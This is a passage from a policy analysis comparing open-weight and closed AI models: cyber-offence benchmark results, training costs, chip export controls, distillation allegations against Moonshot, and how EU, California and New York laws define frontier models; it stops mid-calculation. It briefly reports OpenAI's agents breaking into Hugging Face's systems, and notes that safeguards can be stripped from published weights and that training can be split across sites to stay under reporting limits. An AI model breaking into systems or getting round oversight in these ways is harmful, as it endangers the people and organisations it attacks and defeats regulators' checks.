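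*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks more broadly. It finds the same trend in both, but public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overestimate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of those companies may run open-weight models badly. AISI likewise thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

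An average also hides uneven abilities. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, found that GLM-5.2 had technical skills comparable to those of closed models on limited tasks. But it solved no challenges in a benchmark of long attacks, on which GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. Irregular attributes the gap to difficulty sustaining a long chain of dependent steps rather than to weaker cyber techniques.

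Comparisons of public models can miss the most capable systems, because companies hold some closed models back. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Raschka's count leaves out such models, so it measures how long the public waits rather than how far ahead the best private system is.

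Open-weight models are cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on an AISI cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help if success is partly luck, but a model that always gets stuck at the same step gains little from them.

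### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

No open-weight model leads on every measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score on Raschka's index, and GLM-5.3 leads on Epoch AI's cyber index. A third measure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on its rankings for the week to 22 November, lists these scores:

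| Model | General ranking | Building web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model in each ranking | 1527 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 1824 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Kimi K3 | 1488 | 1659 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1482 | 1683 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1482 | not listed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not listed | 1658 |
| Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash | not listed | 1638 |

Arena uses the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Gemini 4 Carbon leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 45 points, so voters would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2's lead of 141 points in building web pages corresponds to about 69%. These votes measure what people like, and may not show much about how well models solve problems whose answers voters can't check.

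Kimi K3.1 Pro looks further behind on the current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Tom's Hardware reports a score of 47 for it and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, with models from nearly every leading Western developer in between. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Scores are easier to compare over time if the index never changes, but such an index gradually stops testing what the newest models find hard.

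The best open-weight models are nevertheless good enough for much commercial work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, in the newsletter SemiAnalysis) says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth.

### A forecast from July 2026

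On 12 July 2026 Lambert predicted that an open-weight model "meaningfully above" the range of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 should appear within six months. He based this on the steady gap between open and closed models. He feared that the American government would ban or delay such a model.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 15 days later. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, says Artificial Analysis ranked the model third overall, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka's figures are less favourable. Counting back 95 days from Kimi K3's release gives 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so Kimi K3 at best matched GPT-5.5 on his index. In August, Lambert reported that GLM-5.3 had overtaken Kimi K3 on many benchmarks, and Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some.

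Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger evidence. On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.1 was the first public closed model to reach Kimi's score, so GPT-5.5 and every other public closed model released earlier scored lower. According to Raschka, Moonshot published the weights in early November, less than four months after the forecast.

The main contrary evidence comes from Arena, where voters still prefer Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, to any of these open-weight models. But they also rate Opus 4.6 level with Fable 5.2, so their votes are a poor measure of recent gains in ability. Lambert's forecast had come true for general ability by December 2026.

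### Whether any open-weight model matches Mythos Preview

Lambert also called it inevitable that an open-weight model would soon reach the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, although he expected its performance to be more uneven. Kimi K3 hadn't reached them on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to test how far models could develop an exploit. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

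Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, it would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten further attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access. The range has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for triggering an alarm.

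GLM-5.3 is a closer rival. In the Anthropic test of Chrome flaws that Kumari reported, it produced working exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures whether models can find known vulnerabilities, and beat the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the only models Z.ai tested that did better on the exploit benchmark.

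The CyberGym benchmark can't settle how GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos Preview, because Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum, according to jc-aiwiki (2026), a wiki that summarises an Epoch AI review. According to the wiki, the review put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months doesn't settle the comparison either, because the result depends on the starting date. Counting back from the model's August release gives early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while counting back from Epoch AI's October article gives March or April, close to the announcement.

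The evidence therefore supports the claim that open-weight models nearly match closed ones at writing exploits for known flaws, but not that they do so in cyber ability as a whole. That skill alone can already do damage, because software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

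Lambert said AI's cyber risks began to materialise with the vulnerability disclosures of October 2026. He thought the strain on security teams could also mean that they were finding and fixing flaws faster.

### Why a short lag doesn't mean anyone can build these models

The lag depends on when the first open-weight model reaches a given level of ability, so a single developer can keep it short. Most of the leading open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. These companies are well funded. CAISI reports that Z.ai was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, six months after its shares began trading in Hong Kong. Epoch AI estimates that even Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, two generations old by the end of the year, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about five times the compute used to pre-train the fully open Olmo 3.

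The companies also choose to publish their weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests a commercial reason in Moonshot's case. Demand for Kimi K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's computers, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips, so Moonshot can reach far more users than it could serve itself. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang gives a more idealistic reason, that advanced capabilities should be open to as many people as possible.

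Those reasons could change. If the few leading companies began selling access only through their own services, as American developers mostly do, the lag would grow quickly without any loss of technical knowledge. Lambert doubts this would last. He says training models isn't magic, and the number of organisations able to build them hasn't yet fallen as the required investment has risen. He also sees business reasons for Microsoft and Meta to publish strong models, since free models could increase demand for their other products.

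Using a published model is much easier than building one, but the largest models need far more memory than a home computer has. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so most people use it through a hosting company. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier's performance within a year.

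### What publication makes irreversible

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the model and delay or cancel the release. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. After that, Z.ai could still publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone switch to it. A court or regulator can order a website to remove the files, but that doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Xinhua cites a figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight language models worldwide.

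Anyone with the weights can usually remove a model's safeguards cheaply. People can also make a published model more dangerous long after its release by fine-tuning it or writing a better harness.

Unauthorised users can gain access to closed models too. Lambert points out that a group of Discord users got into Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still limiting it to a small private test. He argues that people have exaggerated the safety of closed services, and that a company with a truly dangerous model shouldn't offer it through a public interface. But a company that discovers such a breach can close the accounts and fix the service.

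The benefits of publication are just as permanent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this overstates the case because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

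## What frontier training costs and who has the computing power

Building the world's most capable model takes tens of thousands of chips, a large staff and enough money for many failed experiments, even if anyone can download the model once it is published. Defenders of frontier regulation think governments can use this expense to find the companies that reach new capabilities first, even if they can't prevent later copies.

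### Why chips are easier to control than code

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare computing power with the other things that go into a model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are physical objects, and while one developer is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it. Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient, and the finished model, on four properties:

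| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements from February 2024. The "medium" rating for how easily people can be excluded from using a trained model makes sense only while the developer keeps the weights private. The ratings for computing power have held up fairly well, but each needs some qualification.

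A large cluster of chips is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had capacities above 100 megawatts in 2023. Smaller clusters are easier to overlook. At the same rate, 750 H100s draw about 1 megawatt, which is roughly the size at which an American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres starts to apply. Even when officials find a data centre, they can't tell from outside whose model is training there. They depend on the owner to tell them, which raises privacy concerns.

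The owner of a chip can also refuse to let someone use it. American export controls rely on this, and since 2022 companies have needed a licence to ship H100s to China. But Chinese developers found they could rent chips abroad instead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot was negotiating in Europe for clusters of at least 8,000 chips. Nvidia had reportedly told its data-centre customers not to give Chinese companies more than 49% of their capacity. To exclude a developer, a government therefore has to regulate the companies that rent out chips as well as those that sell them. After President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, the Chinese government itself blocked the imports to protect its own chip industry.

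Chips are easy to count, but the count shows only how much training their owner could do. Outsiders' estimates of a particular run can be very rough. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that MiniMax spent between $5 million and $51 million on computing for its video model Hailuo 02. MiniMax knows the real figure, so a reporting requirement would give officials much better information than their own estimates.

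Few companies make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre chips at over 90%. Those market shares are dated, but Nvidia still had a great deal of power over supply in November 2026. That month, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-east Asian countries, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

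Cloud computing is similarly concentrated. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it, and Amazon and Google have also invested in it. A regulator can therefore learn a lot by questioning a few suppliers. But Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could concentrate power further or leak commercial secrets.

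### What a frontier model costs

Published figures for the cost of a model can differ tenfold because they count different things. The narrowest figure covers only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate it with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. The estimate for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. At those values, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 executive order, would cost between about $120 million and $560 million. Newer chips and less precise arithmetic would lower the cost.

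The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. Those estimates include only the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. Press reports put GPT-4's cost at up to $100 million. Ten times that would be $1 billion, so Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 must be lower. Estimates therefore depend heavily on which costs are counted.

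Most research and development (R&D) computing goes into other work: testing ideas at small scale, generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI's spending with that of two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before selling shares in Hong Kong:

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
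|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The last column adds up all the final runs that Denain and Wu matched to each period, so a single model cost less than the amount shown. Z.ai's total leaves out the hardware it owned. The shares measure spending rather than computing operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

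Staff are expensive too. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that R&D staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, hardware for 47% to 67% and energy for only 2% to 6%. These shares may have changed, because spending on computing has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI also expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate.

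Finally, a company has to pay for inference when customers use the model. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion a year earlier. That includes both training and inference, so it isn't the cost of a single model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in its latest quarter, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

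*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. The company is counting on future revenue or investment to pay for most of this. By comparison, Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It can pay for a large training run but can't match Anthropic's total spending.

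Moonshot also publishes its weights, so other companies run much of the inference. Compute therefore limits who can train a strong new model much more than who can use one.

### How cheaper training helps both followers and leaders

Even the cost of training falls over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, adapt Tucker and colleagues' model of data efficiency to explain who benefits. In their model, a system's performance p depends on the money i that its developer spends on training compute:

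p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h gives the number of operations that a budget buys, and it improves with better chips. The function f_a gives the performance that those operations produce, and it improves with better algorithms. As both improve, a fixed level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a fixed budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train now, and each year the same money buys g times as much useful training. The cost falls to $10 million, a hundredth of the original, after ln(100) / ln(g) years:

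| Yearly gain, g | Years until the cost is $10 million | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.0 | Moonshot's claim for Kimi K3 over K2, before any fall in chip prices |
| 3 | 4.2 | Close to the fall in the cost of matching GPT-3 |
| 4 | 3.3 | CNAS projection quoted by Kembery |
| 6 | 2.6 | Illustration of faster progress |
| 60 | 1.1 | Illustration of extremely fast progress |

Pilz and colleagues' examples suggest that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of three to four each year. Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of what GPT-3 had cost two years earlier, which is a 3.2-fold drop per year. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop of about 3.8-fold per year. Image-recognition algorithms needed half as much computing every nine months, and chips gave twice as much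 computing per dollar roughly every two years, which together imply a drop in cost of about 3.6-fold per year.

None of these figures is a direct measurement for current frontier models. Mosaic was describing its own product, and classifying images is a narrow task. The more recent figure comes from *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's announcement of the model. The company claims that K3 uses computing power about 2.5 times more efficiently than K2, released a year earlier, and credits changes to the architecture, data and training method.

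Some comparisons suggest much faster progress. Ball gives the example of models with 8 billion parameters matching GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months, which implies a 225-fold reduction in size, or about 37-fold per year. But small models often train on more text per parameter, so their training costs fall less than their size does. They may also have been trained on text generated by larger models, in which case part of the saving depends on money someone else spent. The claim that the cost of general ability falls 60-fold per year would need much stronger evidence.

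The company that spent $1 billion at the start also benefits, because with a threefold yearly gain, the same budget buys 100 times as much useful training after 4.2 years. If the company also doubles its spending each year, roughly the pace implied by the tenfold rise since GPT-4, it will by then be spending about 1,800 times as much as a developer with a constant $10 million, up from 100 times at the start. The gap in ability will grow less than that, because each increase in computing brings a smaller improvement.

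These calculations assume that every developer trains its own model from scratch, but Pilz and colleagues point out that companies can publish their weights and thieves can steal them. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by months rather than years, mainly because well-funded developers publish their weights. Someone with $10 million doesn't need to wait 4.2 years if Moonshot or Z.ai releases an equivalent model next spring.

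### What a rule on the largest developers can achieve

Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest spenders addresses the most severe risks, "at least for a time". Large developers usually reach a new capability first, so requiring them to test their models and share the results can give everyone else advance warning. Governments and software companies can then prepare, perhaps using the leading model to build defences against weaker ones. But this requirement can't permanently stop others from reaching the same capability.

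A warning is much less useful if no defence exists. Some capabilities may favour attackers so strongly that a better model doesn't help the defender. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a protein model that may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with the help of a somewhat weaker model. If the weaker model's ability is already enough to cause a disaster, the leader's further progress offers little protection. They want governments to watch for such capabilities and restrict their spread early.

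The leader's advantage also disappears when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more brought almost no benefit and cheaper systems caught up. An attacker's task could have a ceiling too. Once a model reliably finds the flaws in a certain kind of software, a larger model would find few more.

Some dangerous models may never need much computing power. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. That is a millionth of the 2023 order's general threshold and a thousandth of its lower threshold for biological models. A rule that covers only the most expensive training runs would miss such a model. It could also fail with a large model if the developer discovered a dangerous ability only after release.

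### Whether followers can skip the expensive experiments

Critics of compute-based rules can point out that leading developers spend most of their money finding out what works. A follower that learns this from published papers, former employees or a rival's outputs may need to pay for little more than the final training run. Such a follower could have avoided up to 90% of the computing OpenAI used for R&D in 2024.

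Denain and Wu tested whether followers skip experiments, which should raise the share of their R&D computing that goes to final training runs. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of the largest of the three distillation campaigns disclosed in February 2026. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, though that figure is too low because Denain and Wu couldn't subtract Hailuo's experiments from the total. They consider the evidence inconclusive.

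Supporters of the rules have a harder time explaining the difference in total spending. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on R&D computing as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai, although the figures cover different periods. Distillation, better engineering and lower ambitions may each explain part of the gap. But both Chinese companies spent at least three-quarters of their R&D computing budgets on work other than final training runs, so they evidently hadn't found a way to avoid experiments.

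### Whether reasoning training makes chips less important

Developers now improve their models a great deal through reinforcement learning, which can make them more capable without another large pre-training run. A law that counts only pre-training operations will miss much of this work.

Training a frontier model still takes a lot of computing. Moonshot had Kimi K3 practise tasks in 51 million small, isolated virtual computers, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's independent summary of the technical report. The summary says Moonshot used the savings from a more efficient architecture and better engineering to run this training.

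Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in this stage, and their appendix uses 1% to 10%. At 12.5% of peak speed, each operation costs twice as much as in pre-training at 25%. Chip-hours or spending therefore give regulators a better measure of a developer's effort than the number of operations alone.

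### Training across many sites

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that spreading training over many data centres could make large runs harder to detect. Normally, thousands of chips in one place exchange results continuously over very fast connections. In decentralised training, each site can train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes.

The main difficulty is the connections between sites. Sending Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of parameters takes more than six hours at 1 gigabit per second and less than four minutes at 100 gigabits per second. Developers can compress the changes to the parameters or exchange them less often, but this may make training less efficient. A company with several large data centres and fast links between them can train across sites much more easily than volunteers with home internet connections.

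The developer Ball imagines splits a training run across sites to keep each one below a reporting limit. Suppose the limit is 750 H100s per site, the run lasts 100 days, and the chips reach 25% of their peak speed with no loss from slow connections. Each chip then performs about 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would need about 2,700 chips at four sites. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 47,000 chips at 63 sites.

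Hiding four sites seems much more practical than hiding 63, so this method is more likely to undermine a limit on medium-sized runs than a limit on the largest ones. A law could also count all the chips a customer rents across all locations.

Networks of independent participants are a different problem, because there may be no single customer to regulate. The network Kembery described in 2024 offered 85 A100 chips. Even 85 of the faster H100s would have taken about 150 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. That example is old, but a network of that size would have to grow several hundredfold to complete such a run within a year.

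### Whether Chinese chips can replace American ones

American control of computing power also depends on China's continuing need for foreign chips. Another article in Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, entirely on Chinese-made chips. The analyst Triolo told the magazine that this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022, when the United States introduced its broad export controls.

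Meituan's claim suggests that Chinese chips are good enough to train a very large model. It doesn't show that China can make enough of them for all its leading developers, or that LongCat matches the best models. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters in November 2026 that the computing capacity available in China couldn't make up for losing Moonshot's overseas supply. Another person said the company plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

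Sastry and colleagues warned that chip controls could encourage a country to develop its own supply. If China succeeds in doing so, American export controls will lose much of their effect. Chips will still be physical and countable, but the Chinese government will control Chinese developers' supply, so rules that depend on computing power would need its cooperation.

### The allegations about Kimi K3

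Kimi K3 is a useful test because American officials say Moonshot obtained both a rival's outputs and restricted chips. Six days after Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

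The second allegation, as quoted, doesn't mention K3, although The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* presents both the distillation and the chips as ways in which Moonshot built that model. Renting restricted chips abroad was a widely used loophole at the time, so using them in Thailand wasn't necessarily illegal.

Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's performance gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. That explanation is consistent with the efficiency improvement Moonshot claims over K2, but it doesn't rebut the allegation about Thailand. The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". China's Commerce Ministry also denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was common in both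 countries, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Lambert doubts that Fable came out early enough to influence K3.

A rival's outputs alone wouldn't have been enough to build K3, as a rough calculation shows. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Assuming Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 25% utilisation, 8,000 H100s could do this in about 110 days, while 750 would need more than three years. The computing would cost roughly $32 million to $63 million at Denain and Wu's prices, excluding experiments and reinforcement learning. GB300s are faster, so Moonshot would need fewer of them. A large set of a rival's answers would probably cost less than $10 million, but Moonshot would still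 need the chips to train a model of this size on them.

If Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand, that supports the view that a near-frontier developer needs advanced chips, but it also means export controls failed to keep those chips from Moonshot. If Moonshot used only chips it could get in China, the controls limited Chinese developers less than their supporters hoped. Proof that Moonshot distilled Fable wouldn't show how much K3 depended on distillation, since Moonshot could have used Fable's answers for only a small part of the training.

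Moonshot's experience is better evidence, because both model outputs for distillation and overseas computing became harder for it to get. In the Reuters report in The Business Times, people familiar with the company said that American companies' safeguards against distillation had slowed its development, and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. If it lost all access to overseas computing, Moonshot expected the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or longer, which could delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027.

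Z.ai was having similar trouble. It missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because of the safeguards. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claimed that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters.

These sources are anonymous, and most of the delays are forecasts. Still, they suggest that Chinese developers need both outputs and computing power, and can partly make up for a shortage of either. The restrictions may therefore slow Moonshot by six months or more per major release. They would delay open-weight models in general by that much only if no other well-supplied developer released an equally capable model first.

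## Whether legal definitions cover distilled, modified and combined models

Governments can use the cost of frontier training to decide whom to regulate, but they need a legal definition to do so. The European Union, California and New York all define the most advanced models mainly by training compute. These definitions clearly cover a very large closed model, but they mostly leave out models distilled from it, modified open-weight models, and systems that combine several models.

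### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models" and sets stricter duties for those with "systemic risk", a category for models with the most advanced capabilities. Officials presume that a model has such capabilities when its "cumulative" training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from intruders. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

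A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and it can change the threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The Commission also specifies what a developer must add up for the 10²⁵ threshold:

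| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
| Generating private synthetic data, including answers the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer builds on or merges | Training reward models |
| | Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the researchers something |

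A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifications above the one-third threshold as exceptional.

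Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some duties if their licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model freely. They don't have to write technical documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Kimi K3's pre-training alone probably exceeded the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so the exemption wouldn't help Moonshot. Pre-training for Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra stayed below that threshold.

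### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Because the definition depends on compute, publishing a model's weights doesn't take it outside the definition. A developer has additional duties if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

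California's legislators knew that this would leave some models out. In the statute's opening findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that additional legislation might then be necessary.

New York's legislators at first tried to cover distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. Duties fell only on "large developers", who had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

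The distillation clause covered only "supervised learning", in which a student model imitates examples, so it might not have applied to a developer who used the teacher model to grade answers during reinforcement learning. The student also had to be smaller than its teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". Developers of closed models often keep their models' size secret, so a student's developer might not know whether its model was smaller.

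New York's amendments removed both distillation and the dollar cost from the final law's definition of a frontier model, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments also replaced the spending test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* likewise says that the final law doesn't cover distilled models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the risk and insurance publisher IRMI.

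In the amended text from the New York State Senate, the final law defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says New York borrowed its categories of developer from California. A company that only hosts, fine-tunes or builds on another company's model therefore isn't a frontier developer in either state.

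### Four cases

Four imaginary products show where these definitions stop.

**A closed model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP** exceeds the EU threshold by a factor of 50 and the American ones by a factor of five. At the chip prices Denain and Wu used, the computing would cost about $600 million to $2.8 billion, far above the $100 million threshold in New York's 2025 bill.

**A student with 32 billion parameters, distilled from the closed model.** Suppose the developer trains it the way DeepSeek trained its R1 student of this size. The base model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one pass through 4.3 billion tokens of the teacher's answers takes about 8.3 × 10²⁰. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token, producing the answers adds

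2 × 10¹² × (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

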